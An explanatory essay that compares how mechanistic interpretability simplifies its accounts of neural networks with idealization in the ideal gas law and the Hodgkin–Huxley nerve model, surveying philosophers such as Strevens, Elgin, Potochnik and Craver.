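# How far an explanation of a neural network may simplify: idealization in science and in interpretability

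## What it means to simplify an explanation of a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain what a trained neural network does by finding the mechanisms inside it, much as a physiologist explains a heartbeat by what the parts of the heart do. A large network contains billions of numbers, too many to include in an explanation that a person could follow, so researchers leave most of them out. Some of what they do include is not strictly true of the network.

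Other sciences also simplify their explanations. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas with particles that never interact, and economists explain markets with agents who know everything. Philosophers of science have long argued about when a description that contains such a falsehood still explains anything. For neural networks, the question is which omissions and distortions an account can contain and still explain the network.

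### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, which might represent the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, into output numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. It does this through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The number the neuron then passes on is its activation. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. People choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

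Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on the transformer, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of components around a shared channel. This channel, the residual stream, is a list of numbers that the network keeps for each word or piece of a word in a text. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so what the network computes at a late word can depend on an early one. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Because the components add their outputs to the stream, researchers can write the stream at any layer as a sum, with one term for the input and one for each earlier component, and study what each term does.

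### Why a complete record does not explain

Anyone who holds a copy of a network can read all of these numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out how odd it is that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any value at any point, yet still understand the system as a whole poorly. They compare this to a biologist who knows precisely which reactions occur in every cell of a body.

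The obvious candidate for a complete explanation is a trace, a record of every multiplication and addition the network performed to turn one particular input into its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. In the second part of their series, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they grade it against a list of explanatory virtues. The trace does very well on precision, accuracy and falsifiability. But it compresses nothing, and it fails on unification because it treats each input separately, so the trace for one sentence doesn't help predict what the network will do with the next.

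An exact copy of the weights does not explain the network either. It matches the network's output on every input, even when someone makes the same change to the internal values of both, so no other description can be more accurate. But anyone who wanted to know why the network did something would have the same question about the copy.

Low-level detail can even hide the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. Any single carcinogen makes a difference to only a narrow subset of cases, whereas smoking makes a difference to most, and a list of carcinogens would obscure this. But an explanation still needs some detail. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations by its "hallucinogenic virtue", an old joke repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, only redescribes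 what the powder does. A good explanation therefore lies somewhere between a redescription and a copy. Making an explanation shorter is not enough, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes the tension explicit by splitting the quality of an explanation into two quantities, its faithfulness to the network and its complexity.

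### A network of two neurons

A very small network that computes the distance between two numbers, a and b, can introduce the terms used here. Neuron 1 computes a − b, neuron 2 computes b − a, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two resulting activations. For the inputs 7 and 4, the activations are 3 and 0, so the output is 3. For 3 and 8, the activations are 0 and 5, so the output is 5.

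A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Neuron 1, for example, represents the amount by which the first number exceeds the second. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for using the word both for the property and for the piece of the network that carries it. Using it only for the property is clearest. In large networks a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers instead look for features in directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many activations. In this network, the activation of neuron 1 minus that of neuron 2 is also a direction. It always equals a − b, including the sign, which neither neuron represents by itself.

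An *intervention*, which sets an internal value by hand and observes the effect on the output, shows whether the network uses that sign. With the inputs 7 and 4, if we swap the two activations, neuron 1 holds 0 and neuron 2 holds 3. The activations now indicate that the second number is larger, but the output is still 3. We can therefore read which number is larger from the neurons, even though this information makes no difference to the result. The same thing happens in real networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require. For this reason, Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if changing it also changes the network's behaviour.

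An *ablation* removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. The result is less conclusive than it looks, because when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues conclude that the change in the output reflects both the missing part and how the rest of the network reacts.

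A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to some researcher, carries out a task. Suppose someone proposes neuron 1 alone as the circuit for distance. The test is to ablate neuron 2 and compare:

| Inputs | Whole network | Neuron 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 and 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | 5 | 0 |

*Faithfulness* is how close this agreement is, and its value depends on the measure used. Three in four outputs are right, but the average error is 1.25, a third of the average output. Faithfulness also depends on the inputs, since the circuit is perfect if the first number is always the larger and useless if it is always the smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. An explanation's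 *scope* is the set of inputs and interventions for which someone claims it holds.

Matching the network's outputs is not enough either. On a rival account, the network finds the larger number, finds the smaller one, and subtracts. This account gets every output right but is false of this network, because with the inputs 7 and 4 the neurons hold 3 and 0, and nobody could recover the 7 from those. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the rival behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, since its intermediate steps do not match the network's. Philosophers of biology draw a related distinction between *how-possibly* explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and *how-actually* explanations, which describe the one that does (Craver 2006, *When mechanistic models explain*). The rival was a how-possibly explanation until somebody looked at the neurons.

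The correct account is also deeper. *Explanatory depth* here means the range of "what if things had been different" questions that an explanation lets us answer correctly. "It computes the distance" lets us answer questions about other inputs. "It adds the excess of a over b to the excess of b over a, and a separate neuron computes each" lets us answer those questions and also predict what happens if we silence neuron 2.

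### Leaving out, distorting and approximating

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, a paper on how to tell helpful distortions from deceptive ones in explanations of AI, uses the official London Tube map as an example. The map omits how deep the tunnels run. This is *abstraction*, which leaves out a detail without saying anything false about it. The map also draws neat lines where the real tunnels rarely run straight. This is *idealization*, a deliberate misdescription that the designers keep because it makes the map easier to use. A guidebook that puts two stations one kilometre apart when the measured distance is 1.1 kilometres gives an *approximation*, an inexact description with an error that one can state. The philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones, quoted in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (2025), writes that idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood", while abstraction "involves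 the omission of a truth".

The map's false shapes do no harm to a passenger working out how to get from one station to another. The passenger needs to know the order of the stations and where lines meet, and neither depends on how the tunnels bend. The connections, unlike the bends, are *difference-makers* for this question. (Michael Strevens's account of idealization rests on the rule that a model may distort only what makes no difference.) But the same map can badly mislead someone who wants to walk between two stations.

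Explanations of networks contain all of these. Training would be unlikely to give neuron 1 weights of exactly 1 and −1. If the weights were 0.98 and −1.01, "it computes a − b" would be an approximation, and for 7 and 4 the activation would be 2.82 instead of 3. The textbook picture of the transformer as a sum of contributions is also simplified, because it leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream between components. Barez and colleagues omit this step from their equations on the grounds that, for any fixed input, it is close to a simple linear adjustment.

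The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* summarises John Norton's distinction between approximation and idealization, which depends on what a statement is about. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, as when we say that the pendulum on the wall takes roughly two seconds per swing. If we reason instead about a pendulum with a massless string and a bob of no size, we are studying a different, imaginary pendulum, which Norton calls an idealization. *Stand-in* is a less ambiguous word for it. The distinction matters because a fact about a stand-in needs further argument before we can apply it to the real thing.

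Omissions can mislead more than the Tube map suggests. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, allow that an abstraction can say something false, for instance by neglecting a causally relevant factor. Circuits show why one might agree. "Neuron 1 computes the excess of a over b" is true even though it leaves out neuron 2, but "Neuron 1 computes the distance" leaves out the same neuron and is false whenever b is larger. The omission becomes an error when the explanation suggests that the missing part does nothing. The natural check is to put the detail back and see whether the explanation changes, which philosophers call *de-idealization*. Researchers who study neural networks are unusually well placed to try this because they have access to all the details.

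### Explaining the network and explaining the world

The image model CLIP learned to match pictures with text from the internet. It classifies an apple as a phone when the apple has a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount how researchers found neurons in CLIP that are sensitive to both images and written text. This discovery made the mistake easy to explain and predict, and the explanation is correct even though CLIP's classification is wrong.

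Sullivan distinguishes the Model-Model question, whether an explanation is true of the network, from the Model-World question, whether the network is true of the world. The two require different evidence. Interventions on the network provide evidence on the Model-Model question. But even a flawless account of a network trained on scientific data yields only hypotheses about the science, as Hu and colleagues stress, because the network may compute its answers in a way that has little to do with the processes behind the data. How far an explanation of a network may simplify concerns only the Model-Model question.

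### Whether there is one right account

Calling an explanation a distortion requires some idea of what it distorts, and researchers disagree about what that is. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network which performs well on new inputs contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the computations and representations it learned. They adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism, arguing that if an account correctly predicts the activations in layer after layer, it would be a miracle for it to be far from the truth. This argument is persuasive when an account has no serious competitors, but less so when quite different accounts predict equally well.

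Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition, or way of dividing a network into parts, by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They reject the idea of a single true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, a network may need to be divided one way to control its outputs and another way to detect deception.

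The two positions are probably closer in practice than they sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right precision depends on the purpose, and that guaranteeing the safety of a critical system requires more of it than roughly steering a model. Pluralism does not make every account acceptable. "Distance" and "the sum of two excesses" both correctly describe the two-neuron network, at different levels of detail, but the story about finding the larger number and subtracting the smaller involves steps that never take place. Accounts are harder to judge when the steps take place only approximately, only on some inputs, or alongside others that nobody has found. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an analysis may establish that a particular MLP retrieves facts about Paris without showing whether that MLP is sufficient or is one of several mechanisms that work together to retrieve them.

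## The ideal gas law: false assumptions that help an explanation

At a steady temperature, halving the volume of a gas roughly doubles its pressure. This is Boyle's law, and the ideal gas law extends it to changes in temperature and in the amount of gas. Physicists derive the ideal gas law from assumptions about molecules that they know are false, and they know how large the resulting errors are. The law is therefore a convenient case for asking how a false assumption can help an explanation, and Sullivan uses it as her model of success when she judges explanations of AI systems.

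### From separate molecules to the law

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, R a constant and T the temperature above absolute zero. One mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues derive the law by assuming that the molecules never interact, which means that they take up no room and neither attract nor repel one another.

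Each molecule can then be anywhere in the container, regardless of where the others are. Doubling the volume doubles the number of places for each molecule, so three molecules have 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, times as many arrangements. For N molecules, the number of arrangements is proportional to V^N.

In statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its molecules, pressure equals kT times the rate at which the logarithm of this number of arrangements grows with volume, where k is a constant. The logarithm of V^N is N ln V, which grows at the rate N/V. This gives P = NkT/V, and because Nk equals nR, PV = nRT.

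The derivation relies on the false assumption when it uses V^N. If molecules take up room, each one leaves fewer places for the rest. If they attract one another, they are more likely to be close together. Either way, V^N is wrong and the derivation cannot continue. Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption conflicts with the rest of the derivation, because molecules need to interact a little for the gas to reach a state with a definite temperature and pressure.

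### Putting size and attraction back

The physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions in 1873:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b is the volume that a mole of molecules takes up, so V − nb is the space left to move in. The constant a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another. Attraction lowers the pressure because neighbours pull back each molecule that is about to hit the wall. Halving the volume doubles the number of molecules near each patch of wall and doubles the number of neighbours pulling on each one, so this correction is proportional to the square of n/V. If a and b are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law.

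For carbon dioxide, a is 3.64 L²·bar/mol² and b is 0.0427 L/mol. One mole at 300 K (27 °C) then has these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Ideal law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 litres | 1.039 bar | 1.035 bar | 0.4% |
| 5 litres | 4.99 bar | 4.89 bar | 2% |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 11% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

A distortion is *harmless within a scope* if, over a stated range of conditions, it changes the quantity we want to explain by less than the error we can accept. For the pressure of carbon dioxide at 300 K, the ideal gas law's scope extends down to a molar volume of a little over 10 litres per mole if we accept a 1% error, and a little over 2 litres per mole if we accept 5%.

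The scope also depends on the question. Even in 24 litres, explaining why the pressure is 0.4% below the ideal value requires mentioning attraction between molecules. Whatever the volume, the ideal gas law cannot explain why carbon dioxide turns into a liquid, because molecules that didn't attract one another would not condense. The van der Waals equation does yield such a transition, as Luo and Chua (2026) point out in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. It is still idealized, though, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres.

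Someone who writes "the molecules do not attract one another" may therefore not mean it literally. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, lists four claims that a scientist can make with a false assumption: that the neglected factor is too small to matter for the purpose, that the model applies only to systems in which the factor is that small, that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, and that it belongs to an early version of the model, which scientists intend to correct. The table can support the first two claims, but an assumption's making the mathematics manageable is not evidence that the error is small.

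### Distorting now and correcting later

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin described a practice he named *Galilean idealization*, in which scientists simplify a problem because they can't yet solve it in full, then add the missing details back as they learn how. The step from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation is one example. Another began with Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which had an electron orbiting a fixed nucleus and ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later included relativity and correctly predicted the small splittings in hydrogen's spectral lines, called fine structure.

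McMullin held that the details left out of a model must be added back for theoretical reasons, not merely to fit the data. The van der Waals corrections largely meet this condition, because a and b represent the attraction between molecules and their size. Another equation for gases has eight constants that scientists set by fitting measurements. By McMullin's standard, we would learn less about the original model from that equation's success.

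He also thought that successful corrections are evidence for the original model. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, quotes his reasoning that adding details back works only if the model was an idealization of the object's real structure, and calls it "a cheap way out". The history of the Bohr model supports this objection. After Sommerfeld's success, other discrepancies remained despite every correction, and physicists abandoned the orbits.

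Not every correction brings the model closer to the truth. For carbon dioxide in half a litre, correcting only for the size of the molecules raises the calculated pressure from 49.9 to 54.5 bar, further from the van der Waals value of 40.0. Only the correction for attraction lowers the pressure, by 14.6 bar. Anyone who tested the size correction by itself might conclude that the model was better without it.

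### Keeping a distortion because it shows what is irrelevant

Strevens gives a reason to keep a false assumption even when scientists know how to correct it. On his account, a factor makes a difference if we can't remove it from the correct causal model without losing the result. An explanation needs only the factors that make a difference. Setting one of the other factors to zero or infinity draws attention to its irrelevance. When physicists assume that molecules have no size and so never collide, they signal that collisions don't matter to the explanation of Boyle's law. Philosophers call this *minimalist idealization*.

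Whether attraction between molecules makes a difference depends on how exactly we state the result. Pressure roughly doubles when carbon dioxide is compressed from 48 litres to 24, with or without attraction, but attraction does change the third decimal place. Strevens's account therefore justifies assuming no attraction when we explain Boyle's law as an approximate regularity, but not when we explain the exact pressure.

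To show that interactions matter so little, physicists can begin with a description that includes them. The *virial expansion*, written here for one mole, is:

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B represents interactions between pairs of molecules, C represents interactions among three, and so on. Physicists can derive each term from the forces between molecules and include as many terms as they need. The van der Waals constants for carbon dioxide at 300 K give B = b − a/RT, or about −0.103 L/mol. The term B/V is then −0.004 in 24 litres and −0.21 in half a litre, which accounts for most of the error in the table. The next term is only 0.007 in half a litre. As the volume grows, every term after the 1 shrinks towards zero, leaving the ideal gas law.

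The virial expansion therefore removes idealizations from the gas law. Doyle and colleagues think the simple derivation makes it clearer that interactions are irrelevant to the law, but that the expansion makes it clearer why. They also note that deriving the law from the expansion requires its own idealization, a gas of infinitely many molecules in an infinite volume. Norton denies that taking such a limit counts as idealization.

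### Whether the falsehood itself contributes anything

Catherine Elgin holds that some falsehoods belong permanently in our understanding of the world because they are "true enough", meaning that they depart from the truth in ways that do not matter for the purpose at hand. In a passage that Doyle and colleagues quote, she writes of the ideal gas, "There is no such gas. Indeed, there could be no such gas." On her view, it still exemplifies something about real gases, much as a paint sample shows the colour of a wall without being a wall. The dependence of pressure on volume is easier to see without corrections.

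Doyle and colleagues share her conclusion but refine the example. The gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and contains no claims about molecules. The false assumptions are in its derivation. The law can therefore be approximately true of a gas even if the assumption that molecules do not interact is not. They doubt that this assumption is approximately true, since more than a few molecules in a real gas interact. Their most striking example is liquid helium. If we treat it as a gas of non-interacting quantum particles, we get a transition to a new state at a little over 3 K. Helium does become a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, but at 2.17 K. The assumption is plainly false of a liquid, and the predicted temperature is roughly 50% too high, yet the model predicts the right kind of transition.

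In *Idealizations and Understanding*, Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) argue that such falsehoods are only convenient. They make calculations easier and draw attention to certain facts, but anyone with more patience could learn the same facts from the virial expansion. To show that drawing attention to a fact is not enough to give a falsehood scientific merit, they imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by supposing that the particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The supposition would help these people, but nobody would credit it with scientific merit. Khalifa also co-wrote *Non-Factive Understanding* and gave up part of its argument. The reply is strong for gases because the fuller derivation exists, but it is harder to show that a falsehood was dispensable when nobody has such a derivation.

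In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that scientists are right to keep using the ideal gas law even where they could use something more accurate, because the world is so complicated that an accurate account of one event often hides the pattern that someone wants to understand. Her clearest example is cooperation. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, shows how cooperation can benefit both parties, whether they are bacteria or governments. To show this, theorists assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Replacing that assumption with the real genetics of one species would make the account more accurate, but it would no longer cover governments.

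Potochnik holds that idealizations are everywhere, that scientists need not remove them, and that their falsity helps reveal a pattern of causes. Different researchers can properly use different models of the same thing. (Weisberg counts using several incompatible models together as a further kind of idealization.) But she still requires the idealized model as a whole to be approximately true, though not each assumption in it. Her account explains well why scientists keep the gas law, but by itself it does not explain how they should find where the pattern stops holding.

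### When the distortion runs through the whole model

In the gas law, we can point to each false assumption and ask what it does. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that the false assumptions in many models cannot be separated in this way. One of his examples is the lattice gas, a computer model of a fluid. Its particles are points on a hexagonal grid, and at each step every particle moves to a neighbouring junction in one of six directions. When particles meet at a junction and their momenta cancel, they turn by 60 degrees. With many particles and many steps, the model reproduces large-scale patterns of real flow. But real fluids do not consist of points, move along a grid or follow these rules. If we removed everything false, no smaller, accurate model would remain.

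A model can distort the very process that is supposed to explain the result. Eider ducks that winter in the Arctic dive for mussels mostly at the start and end of the tidal cycle, when strong currents make diving least rewarding. Biologists reproduced this pattern with a model in which the birds gain the most energy they can over the whole cycle, given the time they need for digestion. Models of this kind explain the behaviour by natural selection, but they typically assume an infinitely large population, offspring identical to their parents and selection pressures that never change. These assumptions misdescribe selection itself, which is the difference-maker, so Strevens's rule seems to forbid them.

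Rice and the philosopher Robert Batterman justify such *minimal models* in another way. Physical systems with very different parts can behave alike on a large scale, which physicists call *universality*. In some cases physicists can demonstrate it by *renormalization*, a method that repeatedly replaces a description of a system with a coarser one and shows which details don't affect the large-scale behaviour. If a lattice gas and a real fluid belong to the same universality class, the lattice gas can help to explain the fluid's large-scale flow even though it misrepresents almost everything smaller. The justification then rests on evidence about the whole class, so nobody has to justify each assumption separately. But it covers only the behaviour that the class shares, and it requires evidence that the real system belongs to the class.

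### A defence of checking

Luo and Chua concede much of this, including that nobody can put back every missing detail, because nobody has a complete description of the world. But they reply that de-idealization does not require one. It is enough to show that a model is close, in the respects that matter, to something we have reason to think is more realistic, even if that is idealized too.

Physicists can do this by varying a parameter, such as by letting a and b shrink to zero. When no suitable parameter exists, they can compare models that rest on different assumptions. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Many people suspected that the symmetry had produced the singularities, until Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that they arise without it. Physicists can also track the gap between a model and measurements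 as they refine the model. An early calculation from Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation further, and the gap closed.

We can compare a model with measurements without taking it apart, so this test can be used on models like Rice's. The lattice gas is a relative of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that most physicists at first considered irrelevant to real materials. Opinion changed in the 1960s, after new measurements near the critical point, where the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears. For one number that describes how pressure varies with volume there, older theories gave 3, the Ising model gave 5.2, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model's error of 1.0 was only slightly smaller than the older theories' error of 1.2. Luo and Chua put more weight on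 the fact that results from better calculations and better experiments later moved closer together.

Rice also argues that an abrupt change such as boiling appears in the mathematics only for infinitely many particles, so scientists cannot remove this idealization. Luo and Chua answer that a large finite number is enough to account for what anyone observes. Their argument about checking models in general is stronger than Rice's, since the Ising model shows that scientists can test a thoroughly false model. But being able to test a model does not mean that its falsehoods are limited to irrelevant details, so Rice's objection to Strevens stands.

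### The test that each view would set

Agreement with measurements can also arise because errors cancel. Suppose we heat the mole of carbon dioxide in its half-litre container to 1025 K. By the van der Waals equation, the size of the molecules now raises the pressure by about 9% and their attraction lowers it by almost as much. The ideal gas law, which ignores both, is wrong by less than 1%. The philosophers' tests give different verdicts on its use here:

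| View | Test for a simplified model | The hot carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| McMullin | Put the details back for theoretical reasons. Does the model improve? | Yes, if size and attraction go back together |
| Strevens | Remove each distorted factor from the more accurate model. Does the result survive? | No. Without attraction, the pressure is 8% higher |
| Elgin | Is the departure from the truth harmless for this purpose, and does the model display a feature that the system has? | Yes for estimating the pressure, no for explaining why it is so close to the ideal value |
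| Potochnik | Does the model reveal a pattern that the system follows and that answers the question? | Yes, if the question is how pressure varies with volume at this temperature |
| Batterman and Rice | Do systems with different details share the behaviour, and does this one belong among them? | No. In another gas, the errors would cancel at a different temperature |
| Luo and Chua | Does the model stay close to something more realistic as conditions change, and where does it stop? | Only near this temperature. At 300 K the error is 25% |

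## The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse: possible and actual mechanisms

A nerve cell sends signals along its axon, a long thin fibre, as brief pulses of voltage called action potentials, or nerve impulses. At rest, the inside of the fibre is 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, the voltage rises by about 100 millivolts and falls back within a few milliseconds, and this change travels along the fibre. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952), the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley calculated the shape and speed of the impulse from measurements on the giant axon of the squid, which is about half a millimetre thick.

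Physicists who use the ideal gas law know which of its assumptions are false and how large the resulting errors are. Hodgkin and Huxley had equations that reproduced the nerve impulse, but they could not tell whether every term stood for something in the membrane. Philosophers still disagree about whether the equations explained the impulse.

### The membrane as an electrical circuit

Hodgkin and Huxley treated a patch of membrane as a small electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, because it keeps charged atoms, or ions, apart on its two sides. Ions can also cross it by three parallel routes: one for sodium, one for potassium, and a small leak for the rest. The total current is:

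I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_L (V − V_L)

The first term is the current that charges the capacitor. Each of the other terms is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. The conductance measures how easily an ion crosses the membrane, and the driving force is the difference between the voltage V and the voltage at which that ion would stop flowing. The constants g_K and g_Na are the largest possible conductances for potassium and sodium. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, and n⁴ and m³h give the fractions of the potassium and sodium maximums available at each moment.

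A stimulus that raises the voltage far enough increases the sodium conductance. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which increases the sodium conductance even more. Then the sodium conductance declines, the potassium conductance grows, and potassium flows out until the voltage falls back.

### Fitting the conductances

During an impulse, the voltage and the conductances affect each other. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this feedback loop with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying the necessary current. At a constant voltage the capacitor term is zero, so the clamp current equals the ionic current. They also replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which let them separate the sodium current from the potassium current.

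When Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage, the potassium conductance grew slowly at first and then faster, but when they lowered the voltage, the conductance began to fall at once. They reproduced this by making the conductance proportional to n⁴, where n approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the distance left. If n has a time constant of one millisecond, then half a millisecond after it starts to climb from 0 towards 1, n is 0.39 but n⁴ is only 0.02. Half a millisecond after it starts to fall from 1 towards 0, n is 0.61 but n⁴ is already down to 0.14.

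One can picture four charged particles that must all be in position before potassium can pass through a path in the membrane. If n is the chance that each particle is in position, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that the path opens only when the last particle is in position but closes as soon as any one leaves.

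The sodium conductance rises and then falls even if the voltage stays high. Hodgkin and Huxley could have described this with a single variable and a more complicated equation, but they found two variables simpler to apply. In the term m³h, three activating particles move into position quickly (m), and a fourth particle blocks the path more slowly (h falls).

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the potassium curves from one axon at twelve voltages, choosing the final value and time constant that best matched each curve. The time constant fell from about 5 milliseconds for the smallest voltage steps to about 1 millisecond for the largest. They then pooled results from several axons and looked for simple formulas that gave the rates at any voltage. A fifth or sixth power of n might have matched the initial delay better than the fourth, but they judged that the improvement was not worth the trouble.

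### From the clamp to the travelling impulse

The equation for a travelling impulse contains its speed, which Hodgkin and Huxley did not know in advance. They guessed a value and calculated the voltage forward in small steps of time. If the guess was wrong, the voltage went towards infinity, in one direction for a guess that was too low and in the other for one that was too high. Only the right speed brought the voltage back to rest. They calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second for a fibre at 18.5 °C, using its measured radius and electrical properties. The impulse in that fibre travelled at 21.2 metres per second, so the calculated speed was 11% too low.

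This is better evidence than a close fit would have been, because Hodgkin and Huxley based the equations on measurements of clamped membranes, in which no impulse occurs, and did not adjust them afterwards. The equations also predicted a firing threshold of about 6 mV, compared with about 8 mV in the experiment, and a period after each impulse when the axon cannot fire again.

Hodgkin and Huxley could trace some of the errors to particular simplifications. They blamed the calculated impulse's overly sharp peak on the missing delay in the potassium conductance. To check this, they calculated an impulse that starts when a current that has been holding the voltage below its resting level stops. In this case n begins unusually low, so the potassium conductance takes longer to rise, and the peak was higher and rounder. They had no satisfactory explanation for another error, an overestimate of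 how much potassium the axon exchanges with its surroundings during each impulse. They also limited the equations to short-term responses of an isolated squid axon, which slowly runs down because nothing restores its ions.

### What Hodgkin and Huxley claimed

Hodgkin and Huxley were cautious about mechanisms because an earlier proposal of theirs had failed. They had first supposed that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule, and this model matched the sodium current measured 0.2 milliseconds after a change in voltage. But it implied a large outward current before the inward one, which their recordings did not show.

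Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that their interpretation of n, m and h in terms of particles was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". They expected equations of a very different form could have fitted the voltage-clamp data equally well, and they denied that the success of their own equations was evidence for the particles. But in the next paragraph they claimed to have shown that fairly simple permeability changes of the kind they had measured were "a sufficient explanation" of the impulse and related effects.

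None of Hodgkin and Huxley's papers mentions ion channels, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*. We now know that ions cross the membrane through channels, which are proteins with a pore that opens and closes. The potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, which is close to what n⁴ suggests, but the subunits do not cross the membrane as the imagined particles did. A ball of protein on a flexible chain does block an open channel, by swinging into the pore.

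### Whether the equations explained the impulse

Craver compares the equations to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear without describing what moves them. He thinks that adding the story about particles gives at most a how-possibly sketch. A *sketch* is an account of a mechanism with gaps in it. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observed that Hodgkin and Huxley could have put the conductances in a lookup table. Craver accepts that they knew more than they wrote into the equations, including that ions carry the current through the membrane. He also accepts that this background knowledge partly explained the impulse.

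Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this criticism into a general rule, the *model-to-mechanism mapping requirement*. A model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the relations between variables correspond to causal relations between those things. The terms of the 1952 model meet the requirement to different degrees:

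| Term | Counterpart known in 1952 | Counterpart known now |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | The membrane's ability to store charge | The same |
| Sodium and potassium conductances | How easily each ion crosses the membrane | The combined effect of many open channels |
| n⁴ | None, only a fitted curve | Roughly, four subunits that change shape |
| m³h | None, only a fitted curve | Roughly, the opening of a channel and its later blocking |

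Craver calls the match in the last two rows imperfect and a matter of luck. That seems right, since Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power for convenience and thought a fifth or sixth might fit better.

The requirement is weaker than some critics have assumed. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) reply that an explanation needs only some information about the mechanism, and that whether a law is explanatory depends on what we want to explain. The ideal gas law helps to explain why a balloon popped when heated with a hair dryer, but it does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Similarly, a rise in sodium conductance explains why the voltage rises, but m³h cannot explain why the sodium conductance rises, because it only describes that rise.

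Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, argues that the model's lack of molecular detail is not a gap in its explanation. He thinks the model shows how many small events add up to an impulse, which requires knowing very little about each one. It is enough to know that the membrane contains many separate gates, that each is either open or closed, and that each opens with a probability that depends on the voltage and not on its neighbours. If each of 100 gates has an even chance of being open, the number open will typically differ from 50 by about 5, or 10%. With a million gates, the typical deviation is about 500 in 500,000, or 0.1%. The total conductance is therefore almost perfectly smooth, although each gate switches abruptly and at random.

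Sigworth and Neher saw these abrupt steps when they recorded from single sodium channels in 1980. The sum of several hundred recordings was a smooth curve like that of a whole cell. Levy stresses that this confirmed the picture without requiring knowledge of what a channel looks like. The smooth curve misdescribes any single channel, but this does not matter when describing a whole axon.

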